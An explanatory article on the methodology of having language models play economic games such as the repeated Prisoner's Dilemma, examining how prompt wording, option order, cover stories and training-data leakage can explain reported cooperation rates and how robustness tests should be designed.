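# Prompt wording and data leakage as explanations of how language models play games

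## How a game experiment with a language model works, and what could produce its result

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to continue a passage of writing, then trained further to follow instructions. Researchers in economics, psychology and computer science now have these models play games that their fields have long used to study people, especially the Prisoner's Dilemma. They describe the game in writing, ask the model for a move, and count how often it chooses each one. From these counts they have concluded that models cooperate more than people do, that models are slow to forgive, or that groups of models settle on shared conventions.

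These counts are harder to interpret than counts of human choices. The model learns about the experiment only from the text it receives (the prompt), so incidental wording can affect its choices as much as the stakes of the game. The model has also probably encountered the game in training. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, note that the training text of these models includes most, and perhaps all, published social science. Researchers call it data leakage, or contamination, when a model's training data contain the game, its solution or its published results, so that the model could recall the response it is meant to generate.

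### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, between cooperating and defecting. With the payoffs that most of these experiments use, a player earns the following points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only one here, because a player who cooperates could always earn more by defecting. The dilemma is that each player ends up with 1 point when both could have had 3. The same argument holds for any payoffs in which defecting on a cooperator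 earns the most, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating alone.

Repeating the game complicates this, because players can respond to each other's past moves. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, constant defection against this opponent earns 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. The best possible score is 32, which comes from cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. So a player who cares only about points may cooperate 90% of the time. But if two such players both know which round is the last, and each expects the other to reason ahead, they should defect throughout. Both will defect in round ten whatever happens earlier, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same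 reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### One experiment from start to finish

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes its full prompts, so its experiment is a good example. Two copies of the same model play each other for ten rounds.

Each copy receives a prompt that opens with a persona, a short description of who the model is supposed to be. Here the persona is a strategic participant who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent. The rules then identify the game as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, give the number of rounds, and describe the other agent as another model with the same prompt framing. A player that expects the other model to make the same choice might compare the 3 points for mutual cooperation with the 1 point for mutual defection, and cooperate. The rest of the prompt contains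 the four payoff combinations, a request for "a reasonable action this round", the history of play, and the required answer format, which is a small machine-readable record containing either Cooperate or Defect and a brief reason.

A program reads the action from that record, calculates the points, adds a line to the history and sends the whole text again for the next round. If it still cannot read the action after a second attempt to extract the record, it enters Defect. This is a sensible way to avoid discarding games, but it makes a model with untidy formatting look less cooperative than it is.

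The history block is the model's only memory of the game, and its length can determine the result. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) set Llama 2 against an opponent who always defects. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, the model learned to defect and kept defecting. When it showed the full history, the model also began to defect but then gradually returned to cooperating, and after the fiftieth round it was cooperating fully.

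Ten rounds make one run, a complete play of the game from a fresh start. Models pick their words partly at random, so Ye and colleagues repeat each condition for 30 runs. The outcome is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player picks the cooperative action:

cooperation rate = rounds in which the agent cooperated ÷ rounds played

Thirty runs of ten rounds with two agents yield 600 decisions but only 30 independent observations, because each move within a run depends on the moves before it. The run is therefore the unit of statistical analysis. Different patterns of play can also produce the same average. A cooperation rate of 90% could come from 27 runs of unbroken cooperation and 3 of unbroken defection, or from 30 runs in which both agents defect only in the last round. The second pattern looks like planning, whereas in the first, chance seems to determine at the start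 how the agents play for the whole run.

None of this guarantees that the model has understood the rules, so Fontana and colleagues asked their models questions about the prompt, such as the lowest payoff available in a round or what a player did in round five. The models answered most of these questions correctly 80 to 100% of the time. Llama 2 did badly on running totals until the researchers wrote the totals into the prompt.

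### The other games that recur

The same procedure works for other games. The settings below come from *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026). Bin Tareaf ran twelve openly downloadable models through five games and compared the results with human benchmarks, which are published figures or distributions from experiments with people.

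In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so the group gets 1.6 points but the contributor gets back only 0.4. The equilibrium contribution is therefore zero, although all four would earn 32 points instead of 20 if everyone contributed everything. People contribute about half of their points at first and less in later rounds.

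In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about points accepts anything above zero, and a proposer who knows this offers almost nothing. Human proposers offer about 40% of the points on average, and human responders reject about 16% of offers.

In the 11–20 money-request game, two players each ask for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra points. The obvious choice is 20, but 19 earns the bonus against a player who asks for 20, and 18 earns it against a player who asks for 19. A player's request therefore roughly indicates how many steps ahead they reason. No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because at least one player can always gain by changing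 their request. The most common human request is 17.

The naming game involves no conflict of interest. Bin Tareaf repeatedly pairs 24 agents at random. Each agent in a pair proposes a name from a list of ten, and the pair succeeds if the names match. Each agent has a memory of its last five encounters. If the population comes to share one name, it has formed a convention, meaning a common choice among options that would have worked equally well.

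### Three explanations of one number

Suppose a model cooperates in 90% of its decisions in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It may be responding to the incentives, having compared a steady 3 points per round with a one-time 5 points followed by retaliation.

The model may instead be responding to the wording. "Cooperate" is a word of praise in most of the text a model learns from, and Fontana and colleagues name a preference for positive terms as one possible cause of Llama 2's drift back to cooperation. Less obviously meaningful features of the prompt can matter more. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points by writing its persona as a bulleted list instead of a sentence.

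The remaining possibility is that the model recalls the literature. This explanation is the hardest to test, because the literature contains several answers. A textbook solution gives a cooperation rate near zero. In experiments with people, average rates run from 20 to 50%, the range that Bin Tareaf uses as a benchmark. Two players of tit for tat, the strategy that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament in 1980, cooperate in every round. A critic who already knows the result can find a text to match almost any rate, so the explanation can be tested only if someone states in advance which result the model is supposed to be repeating.

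Watching the model play more of the same game will not settle what produced its result. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, argues against recall on the grounds that models met situations that no earlier tournament contained, played in markedly different styles despite presumably having learned from the same literature, and gave written reasons that adapted to the opponent. New situations don't rule out recall, because a model could recall a general rule such as tit for tat and apply it to an opponent it has never met. The differences in style are evidence against a single shared script, but models that differ in their sensitivity to wording would show them too. Fontana and colleagues warn that written reasons of this kind are after-the-fact justifications, which a model can make up. Such reasons are stronger evidence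 when the model's moves also respond to the opponent's play.

A better method is to change one thing and see whether the rate changes. An experimenter can change the text while keeping the payoffs fixed, either in wording or in content. A wording change, such as a paraphrase or a new order of options, keeps the rules, payoffs and all other information the same. A content change keeps the payoffs but gives the model different information, for instance that the players are old friends, which a reasonable player might well act on. The line between the two is open to dispute. Ye and colleagues count a moralised description of the game as a change of representation, while Bin Tareaf counts it as a change of content because it adds a judgement about the actions.

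An experimenter can also change the payoffs and leave the rest of the text as it was. For example, mutual defection could earn each player 4 points instead of 1. Both players would then do better by defecting together than by cooperating together, so repeating the game would no longer give them a reason to cooperate. This is an altered-payoff game, a familiar game in which the well-known behaviour is no longer the best choice. The change has to favour a different choice from the one the model already makes. Bin Tareaf's version makes cooperation the better choice in every case, which is a good test for a model that defects but a poor one for a model that already cooperates 90% of the time, because its high rate would then fit all the explanations.

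| Source of the 90% | Wording changes; game easy to recognise | Story and action names change; game disguised | Payoffs turn against cooperation; text looks familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Stays | Stays | Falls |
| Wording | Moves | Moves | Stays |
| Recall | Stays | Moves, if the disguise works | Stays |

No column separates all three explanations, so a study that runs a single check can rule out one and leave the other two possible. Real results will also be less clear-cut than the table's entries. A model may respond partly to the payoffs and partly to the wording. It may also try to follow the payoffs but misread them in an unfamiliar layout, which would look like sensitivity to wording, or miss a changed number, which would look like recall. Comprehension questions help detect both errors. For games with a computable solution, researchers can also avoid well-known payoffs.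 *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes training models on a freshly drawn payoff table at every step, so that there is no stored answer to repeat.

### What a study may claim

How much these explanations matter depends on what claim the 90% figure is meant to support. The narrowest claim is about one model, for example that GPT-5.2 cooperates in this game. If the prompt's wording produced the result, the result supports only a claim about GPT-5.2 with that particular prompt. Recall weakens the claim less, because a model that cooperates from memory still cooperates, and will presumably do so again wherever it recognises the game. But we could not use the result to predict how the model will act in a situation that has the same incentives but isn't labelled a dilemma.

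Claims about language models in general are more open to doubt. In Bin Tareaf's standard version of the repeated game, average cooperation ran from 0% in one model to 100% in several others, so one model's result doesn't show how the rest will play. Ye and colleagues ask for evidence from several leading models before anyone writes about "LLM agents" as a class. Even agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems if they are recalling their training data, because they have learned from much of the same text and their results are not independent.

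Other studies use the model as a stand-in for people, as Horton and colleagues intend. Leakage is the most serious threat to this use. A close match to the published human figure makes the simulation look good, but the model could also produce that match by having memorised the figure. Horton and colleagues warn that memorised results can make a brittle simulation look robust, so when they re-ran a classic survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm, they also translated it into ten languages and rewrote it around other goods, such as bread before a holiday. Wording can also produce a false match if a researcher tries several prompts and keeps the one that gives the result closest to the human benchmark.

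To claim that a result shows a group dynamic is to claim that the agents influenced one another and that this influence produced the shared outcome. That claim can be false even when the outcome is real, because the models may be recalling it from their training data. If all 24 agents in a naming game favour the same name before they meet, they will match at once and no convention will have spread. Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that the best-known result of this kind might be a reproduction of published experiments, and Bin Tareaf set out to test this. Prompt wording can also affect a group's result, because one agent's answer becomes part of the next agent's prompt. A slight bias in the opening move can then grow from round to round until it resembles a social process. In three of the four models that Ye and colleagues tested, switching the persona from a sentence to bullet points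 had a larger effect when two copies of the model played each other than when one copy faced opponents with fixed strategies. In the fourth model, the effect was smaller when two copies played each other.

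## Rewording the prompt while keeping its information

The most direct way to test whether a result depends on the prompt's wording is to reword the prompt and rerun the experiment. It is hard to ensure that both versions contain the same information, and many published variants do not.

### How a paraphrase test works

The researcher starts by writing variants of the prompt. Suppose the original states that the game lasts ten rounds and that both players choose at the same time. A fair variant might state that there are ten rounds and that neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. A version with "several rounds" instead of "ten rounds" would not be a paraphrase, because it leaves out which round is the last.

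The next step is to check that each variant keeps the original's information. A reader who has not seen the original can try to use the variant alone to write down the payoff table, the number of rounds and what each player knows. Asking the model comprehension questions about each version can then show whether it misreads any of them.

Everything except the wording has to stay the same, including the model, the opponent, the length of the history, and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is). The program that reads the answers can also affect the results. Ye and colleagues count unreadable answers as defection, but they log whether each answer was readable, so readers of their data can tell untidy formatting from a change in play.

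Each version then needs many runs, because a difference between two wordings means something only if it exceeds the chance variation between runs with identical wording. The comparison itself is simple:

wording effect = average cooperation rate with the variant − average cooperation rate with the original

A confidence interval shows how precisely the runs estimate the effect of a rewording. When Ye and colleagues replaced a prose persona with a bulleted one, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell by 75.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 62.0 to 88.3. Researchers who test many variants also need to correct for the number of comparisons, because with 71 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant even if wording had no effect.

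### Three layouts of one persona

The 75-point fall comes from the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which two copies of a model play each other. Ye and colleagues wrote the persona in three layouts (prose, a bulleted list and a two-column table) and completed 30 runs with each layout in four models. The changes in cooperation rate, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Change of layout | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
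|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Bullets to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

In their May 2026 position paper, Ye and colleagues reported gaps between prose and bullets of about 76, 77, 36 and 1 points, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Their October analysis made that correction and still found the gaps. It also suggests that DeepSeek is slightly less steady than the 1-point gap implied, because the model reacts more to the table than to the bullets. Still, all of DeepSeek's changes are much smaller than the largest changes in the other three models.

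Ye and colleagues treat the three personas as matched in content. In the printed texts, the bullets and the table share the same four phrases, but the table adds a label to each one.

| Prose | Bullets and table | Label in the table |
|---|---|---|
| "a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | Goal |
| "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | Observation focus |
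| "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | Strategy |
| "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | Style |

The versions are close in meaning but not strictly identical. In the prose, the participant focuses on the long-term payoff, and competitiveness is a condition at the end of a sentence. In the bulleted list, staying competitive is an instruction with the same standing as the payoff. The difference could matter in this game because a defector never ends a round with fewer points than the opponent, so a player who mainly wants to avoid falling behind should defect. The table again puts the payoff first, marking it as the goal and competitiveness as a matter of style.

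This reading fits GPT-5.2, which cooperates almost equally with the prose and the table and far less with the bullets. It fits Claude Haiku fairly well. It doesn't fit Gemini, where the table lowers cooperation as much as the bullets do, or DeepSeek, where the table lowers it more. So a difference in meaning may explain some of the effect in some models, but no single difference explains the results for all four. A test of layout alone would keep the exact words of the prose version and add only line breaks and bullet marks.

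Even the apparent match between prose and table in GPT-5.2 depends on the opponent. The position paper also reports games against an opponent that cooperates in every round. Cooperating with this opponent earns 3 points a round and defecting earns 5, so two prompts can differ by at most 2 points a round. The prose and table versions differed by 2.00, which means the model cooperated in every round with the prose persona and defected in every round with the table. With bullets it earned 1.46 points less than with the table, which means it defected in about 27% of rounds. Averaged over four fixed opponents, cooperation rates under prose and table differed by 59 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when two copies of the model played each other.

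The two kinds of game use slightly different prompts, which may be part of the reason. The prompt describes a fixed opponent as following an unknown external policy, and a copy as another model with the same prompt framing. A persona that asks the model to look for exploitable patterns gives it more to act on against a fixed opponent. Whatever the reason, a researcher who compared prose and table only in games between copies would have concluded that the two layouts were interchangeable.

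### How often rewording matters

Bin Tareaf tested a wider range of changes than Ye and colleagues, who studied a few closely. His test suite, SILICA, starts each of the five games described earlier from a baseline prompt and changes one feature at a time. Six of the changes affect only the wording: writing the persona as bullets, writing it as a table, writing the history as prose, adding summary statistics, reversing the order of the two actions, and giving the agents personal names instead of letters. Nine others alter the content or the set-up, for example by giving the agents a selfish persona, enlarging the group or lowering the temperature. Not every change applies to every game. The full study has 9,115 runs, with 30 runs per model at the baseline of each repeated game and 10 for each change. One of the twelve models completed only part of the study.

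Wording changes made a significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons, and the other changes did so in 56 of 111. On this evidence, most rewordings have little effect, and models respond far more often to the information in a prompt than to how it is laid out.

The figure of 8 in 71 is rough and could be too high or too low. Bin Tareaf leaves out comparisons in which every run gave the same value, such as a model that cooperates in every round under both prompts. Including these stable cases would lower the share. But ten runs per change, with a correction for the number of comparisons, will miss many moderate effects. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, effects could also be hidden because five of the twelve models cooperated in every baseline round and one never cooperated. A model at 100% cannot cooperate more, and it may lean so heavily towards one action that a change in its inclination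 doesn't change its choice.

The effects that did appear were sometimes extreme. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, formed a shared convention in 90% of its baseline naming games and in none when its persona appeared as a table. With the same change of layout, Qwen2.5-7B put 21% more of its endowment into the common pool in the public goods game. A researcher planning a study with one model can't rely much on the low average, because it doesn't show whether their model and prompt will be among the exceptions.

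Some of the six changes also come closer than others to altering only the prompt's presentation. Replacing letters with personal names may introduce associations with gender or nationality. Summary statistics contain only what the model could work out from the history, but they save it the arithmetic. Reversing the order of two options comes closest, since it keeps every word and number and changes only their order.

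### The order of the options

Swapping the order of the two actions also produced the largest change in cooperation among the wording results that Bin Tareaf singles out, lowering it by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in Llama 3.1. In Qwen3-14B, the two sets of runs had almost no overlap, so the drop did not come from a few unusual games lowering the average.

Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85% of decisions at baseline, well above the human range of 20 to 50%. Swapping the order in which the actions were listed lowered its rate to about 27%, which is within the human range. A researcher who used only the second order could have reported that the model cooperates about as often as people do.

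Language models have a known bias toward options in certain positions in multiple-choice tests, and Ye and colleagues cite work on it from 2024. In a game prompt, this bias can affect the model's choice through several parts of the text. In the prompt that Ye and colleagues print, Cooperate comes before Defect in the list of actions, the payoffs and the answer format. A researcher who swaps the order in only one of these places creates a prompt with mixed orders and might underestimate the effect of order.

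The usual remedy is to use each order in half the runs. This removes the bias from the average, but the average can then be far from the rate under either order. For Qwen3-14B it would be about 56%, although the model cooperates in 85% of decisions with one order and 27% with the other. A reader who sees only the 56% would probably conclude that the model chooses almost evenly between the two actions in either order. Reporting the rate for each order avoids this and requires no extra runs.

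Unlike reordering a list of options, reordering the fields in an answer format can change the model's task. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so anything it has already written can influence what follows. Ye and colleagues ask for an action and then a short reason, so the reason comes too late to affect the move. If the format asked for the reason first, the model would reason before choosing. That would change the prompt's content, and the effect could be large, since an instruction to reason step by step lowered cooperation by 99 points in one of Bin Tareaf's models.

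### The format of the history

A prompt can present past rounds in a table of moves and points or describe them one by one in sentences, and either format can include summary statistics. Ye and colleagues compared the four combinations in the repeated game between two copies of a model.

The largest difference between any two versions was 6.2 points in GPT-5.2, 2.7 in Claude Haiku, 13.8 in Gemini and 1.0 in DeepSeek. Only the GPT-5.2 difference was statistically significant. These differences are modest compared with the effects of persona layout, and Ye and colleagues describe them that way.

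Gemini's difference is more than twice as large as GPT-5.2's but is not significant, because Gemini's runs varied too much for a sample of 30. The data are compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one, so Gemini can't be counted among the models that history format doesn't affect.

All four versions also used the prose persona. In the persona experiment, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of decisions with that persona. If its rate was similar here, a new history format could hardly have raised it and may not have been able to lower it much. A model with the bulleted persona, which cooperated in 23% of decisions, might respond to the history quite differently. Ye and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so their results don't show whether it would. They make a related complaint that two earlier studies did not vary persona layout, game description and history format together. Fontana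 and colleagues varied how much history the model sees, and Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, reported the structure of their prompts.

The table and the sentences clearly carry the same information. Summary statistics are a borderline case. They follow from the history by simple arithmetic, but Llama 2 had trouble with running totals in the experiments of Fontana and colleagues until the prompt included them, so the statistics may give a weak model information it would otherwise lack. Cutting the history short does change the information. Ye and colleagues give "full history vs. last three turns" as an example of a change in representation, but the shorter version removes facts that a player could use, such as the opponent's defection in round two.

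### Paraphrase in the narrow sense

Paraphrasing a prompt changes more of its words than altering its layout or order does, so the meaning has more chances to shift. The same list of examples from Ye and colleagues pairs "Left" with "Democrat" as alternative wordings of a persona. "Left" is a broad political position and "Democrat" refers to an American party, so an agent could reasonably behave differently under each. Renaming the actions makes this problem worse, because a word such as "exploit" implies a judgement about the choice it names.

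The experiments of Ye and colleagues effectively include an unplanned paraphrase test. They compared several descriptions of the game while keeping the prose persona. In GPT-5.2, a moralised description produced 19.3 points more cooperation than the standard one, so the standard rate was at most 80.7%, since no rate can exceed 100%. But in the persona experiment, the same model with the same persona in the same ten-round game cooperated in 98.2% of decisions. Two neutral baseline prompts therefore gave rates at least 17 points apart.

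Comparing the two printed texts suggests a reason. Both name the Prisoner's Dilemma, the actions Cooperate and Defect, the ten rounds and the same payoffs. The standard description, from the second experiment, also tells the model to maximise its total points. Only the description from the persona experiment includes a sentence saying that the other agent is a model with the same prompt framing. If the full standard prompt also omitted that sentence, the model lacked a good reason to expect its opponent to choose as it did, and the 17 points may reflect missing information more than different phrasing. A researcher who compared the two texts quickly would probably have taken them for paraphrases.

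### Translation and payoff units

Unlike rewording in English, translation can test whether a model has learned a fixed response to the English text of a game, because the translated prompt may not trigger that response. Horton and colleagues re-ran their survey question about snow shovels in ten languages partly for this reason.

A careful translation can preserve a game's rules and payoffs, but it is less likely to preserve the associations of the words. For example, the ordinary word for "defect" may suggest treason in one language and a faulty machine in another. The model was also trained on different amounts of text in each language, so it may process some versions of the prompt less accurately.

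The design has a more basic weakness if there is only one prompt per language. Translation changes sentence structure and word choice, so language and phrasing change together. Suppose cooperation is 20 points lower with the French prompt than with the English one. The cause may be French, or it may be the wording of this particular French prompt, just as a particular bulleted list was the cause in GPT-5.2. To separate the two, the researcher needs several paraphrases in each language. If the English versions differ from one another by 20 points, a 20-point gap between English and French is no evidence about language.

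Rescaling the payoffs has the advantage that we can say exactly what it preserves. Multiply every payoff by the same positive number, or add the same number to each, and every comparison between outcomes comes out as before:

new payoff = a × old payoff + b, where a is greater than 0

With a = 10 and b = 0, the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 50, 30, 10 and 0. Defecting still earns more whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation is still better for both than mutual defection. The repeated game also keeps its incentives. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, constant cooperation earned 30 points and constant defection 14. Adding 10 to every payoff raises the totals to 130 and 114, which still differ by 16 points.

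A player who only wants more points should therefore ignore the change. But 30 is more than twice 14, while 130 is only about 14% more than 114, so a player who thinks in proportions may care little about the second difference. Units also matter. Multiplying a sum of money changes more than the wording for a player who dislikes risk or feels bad about costing someone else money, because fifty dollars and five dollars are different stakes to that player.

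Rescaling also makes the game less familiar. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the standard ones, and a model may recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma partly by those numbers. If cooperation changes after rescaling, the cause could be the size of the new numbers or the loss of a cue for recognising the game. SILICA includes a version of each game with shifted numbers, but that version also changes the game's surface, so it cannot isolate the effect of the numbers either.

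### When a result counts as stable

A finding that a rewording made "no significant difference" does not prove robustness, though researchers often treat it as proof. It means only that the data did not rule out an effect of zero, and small or noisy experiments can fail to rule out zero even when the effect is large. Gemini's 13.8 points illustrate the problem.

To claim stability, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a change would matter and then show that the effect is smaller than that. Bin Tareaf does this when he compares models with people. He sets a margin for each of several outcomes, for example 10% of the endowment for contributions to the common pool, and accepts a match only if the 90% confidence interval of the difference lies entirely inside the margin. But he tests his wording changes only for significant differences. The 63 comparisons without a significant effect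 therefore include both prompts that are interchangeable and prompts for which ten runs were too few to detect a difference.

The margin should depend on the claim. A claim that GPT-5.2 mostly cooperates still holds if changing the history format shifts the cooperation rate by 6 points. The same shift would undermine a claim that the model cooperates in 95% of decisions rather than 90%. Ye and colleagues recommend setting the margin before looking at the results, since it is easy afterwards to choose one that fits the finding.

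Many claims are about differences between models, and the question for these is whether the models keep the same ranking when the prompt is reworded. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents at a time play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In every round, each agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6 tokens on average, and the other models between 13.7 and 18.7. The prompts deliberately did not suggest what the agents should aim for. This avoids one problem with the personas of Ye and colleagues, whose models had instructions to seek an advantage.

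Rewording a prompt can change how models rank if it affects some models more than others, as it did in the persona results. Changing prose to bullets lowered cooperation by 75 points in GPT-5.2 and by 1 point in DeepSeek, so the difference between them changed by 74 points even though the models and the game stayed the same.

This threatens the finding of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues more for some pairs of models than for others. The 21% shift that a table persona caused in Qwen2.5-7B would equal about 4 tokens out of 20. That could not close the 13-token gap between o1-mini, the least generous reasoning model, and Llama 3.3, the most generous of the others. It could easily reverse the order of GPT-4o and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, which are about 1 token apart. The broad contrast between reasoning models and the others is therefore more secure than the claim that every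 reasoning model contributes less than every other model.

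## Changing the story and the names of the actions

A prompt can keep every payoff the same and still change the player's situation. The players may be old friends or rival firms, the uncooperative action may be called Defect or Square, and the text may mention what game theorists recommend. Together with changes to the set-up, such changes had a significant effect in 56 of Bin Tareaf's 111 comparisons, far more often than rewording did. We can't attribute all of these effects to flaws in the models, because people also respond to a game's name.

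### People respond to names too

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They told some students it was called the Wall Street Game and others it was called the Community Game, but the rules and payoffs were the same. In the first round, about one third of the Wall Street players cooperated, compared with about two thirds of the Community players. The students' reputations for being cooperative or selfish did not predict their choices.

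The name doesn't change the payoffs, but it may change what a player expects the other to do. A student in the Community Game knows that the other player has heard the same name and may therefore be more inclined to cooperate. Knowing this helps a student who wants to return cooperation and, in a repeated game, anyone who hopes for a steady 3 points a round. In a single round, it doesn't help a student who cares only about their own points, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

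### When sensitivity counts against a result

Suppose a model cooperates with a friend and defects against a rival firm. This is evidence against the claim that the model works out which action earns the most, because the same action earns the most in both stories. The claim that the model behaves as people do would be more doubtful if the story made no difference. A claim about how often the model cooperates can still hold, but it must specify the story.

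Ye and colleagues build this into their audit procedure. Researchers first state their claim, then decide which features of the prompt are relevant to it. For claims about cooperation, Ye and colleagues treat the description of the game as relevant and the layout of the persona as irrelevant. If a relevant feature changes the result, the claim holds only under certain conditions. If an irrelevant feature changes it, the result depends on how the researchers happened to build the simulation.

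A researcher could abuse this distinction by deciding afterwards that any change that altered the result was relevant. Ye and colleagues therefore want researchers to decide before seeing the results. It also helps to test the reason a change is supposedly relevant. If a model cooperates with friends because friends meet again, telling it that these two never will should weaken the effect. If the effect stays the same, that reason can't explain it. The model's choices may instead depend on how many points a friend receives, which needs a separate control, or the model may associate the word "friend" with cooperation.

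### Friends, firms and heads of state

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment on cover stories with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Later models have replaced all three, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The five stories were a summit between heads of state, a meeting between chief executives, a conference of industry leaders making a joint environmental commitment, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends trying to reach a compromise. Lorè and Heydari combined each story with four payoff tables and collected 300 choices per model for each of the 20 combinations.

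The four tables differ in which action is best for a player. Defection is always best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation is always best in Prisoner's Delight. In the Stag Hunt, a player does best by matching the other's choice, and in Snowdrift by doing the opposite.

Lorè and Heydari published the rates for each combination as charts. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) ran no models of their own in *Same Game, Different Story*. They read the rates for two of the stories off those charts, so the percentages below are approximate. Each cell gives the cooperation rate in the story about chief executives, then the rate in the story about friends.

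| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9 → 32 | 0 → 99 | 3 → 91 |
| Snowdrift | 13 → 34 | 0 → 99 | 14 → 93 |
| Stag Hunt | 17 → 34 | 82 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19 → 43 | 100 → 100 | 86 → 100 |

The average difference between the two stories is 44 points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give 31 points in their summary because they shrank every effect by 30% to test whether their conclusion would still hold.

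With the business story, GPT-4 and Llama 2 cooperate least where defection always pays and most where cooperation always pays, so the payoffs clearly influence them. With the story about friends, GPT-4 cooperates almost every time in all four games, and the payoffs make no visible difference. Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-4's explanations there stressed the long-term relationship over the immediate payoff, although the description of the game contradicted this. That counts against the claim that GPT-4 was solving the game. The 99-point change is also far larger than the shift of about 33 points that a new name caused in people.

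GPT-3.5's choices change less, but this doesn't show skill, because a model that ignores the payoffs can also look stable. With the business story, GPT-3.5 cooperated in only 19% of Prisoner's Delight games, where cooperating always earns more.

The friends' story is flawed evidence about friendship because the friends are also trying to reach a compromise, while the chief executives are not. A fairer comparison would include chief executives who want a compromise and friends who are competing. Each relationship also has only one story, so the particular wording of that story could cause part of the effect.

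Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, dealt with this by having Llama 3.3 write 100 stories for each combination of topic, real or imaginary world, and relationship between the players. Each story ended in a choice between A and B, and the models saw it twice, with the letters swapped the second time. GPT-4o cooperated in 72% of its choices with allies, 61% with neutral acquaintances and 44% with enemies. Llama 3.3's rates were 54%, 49% and 40%. These gaps are much smaller than GPT-4's jump from 0 to 99%, perhaps partly because averaging over many stories reduces the influence of any single one.

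Averages can also hide large effects. Overall, GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of choices whether the story's world was real or imaginary. But in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated in 98% of choices when the world was real and 37% when it was imaginary.

Robinson and Burden left payoff numbers out of the stories to make the task less obviously a game to the models. Without the numbers, we can't be sure every story is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. In their printed example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank choose between strict and flexible loan conditions. If both choose strict conditions, they have moderate success, and if only one does, the other gains a short-term boost to its reputation. A reader could easily think that moderate success is worth more than the boost, which would remove the temptation to defect. A model might also be more likely to choose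 one kind of loan condition regardless of the payoffs. Some of the variation between stories may therefore come from differences in what the actions are worth.

### Fairness, exploitation and risk

In Ye and colleagues' moralised prompt, the choice is between cooperating fairly with the other person and exploiting them for personal gain. The table shows the change from the standard prompt in percentage points for all four models. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

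| Description | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | +19.3* | +0.8 | −9.0 | +2.2* |
| Risk | +4.7 | +3.3* | −7.5 | −6.7* |

In their position paper, Ye and colleagues described higher cooperation under the moral description as the most consistent pattern, but only one of the four models, GPT-5.2, shows a large increase.

A player can reasonably respond to the moral description. A player who reads that defecting is exploitation learns how others are likely to judge it, and can expect the other player to have read the same thing. The result supports the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates more when the prompt condemns defection. It is weaker evidence that the moral words caused the increase, because the moralised prompt also leaves out the name Prisoner's Dilemma. A test with four prompts, using moral and neutral words each with and without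 the name, could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the name.

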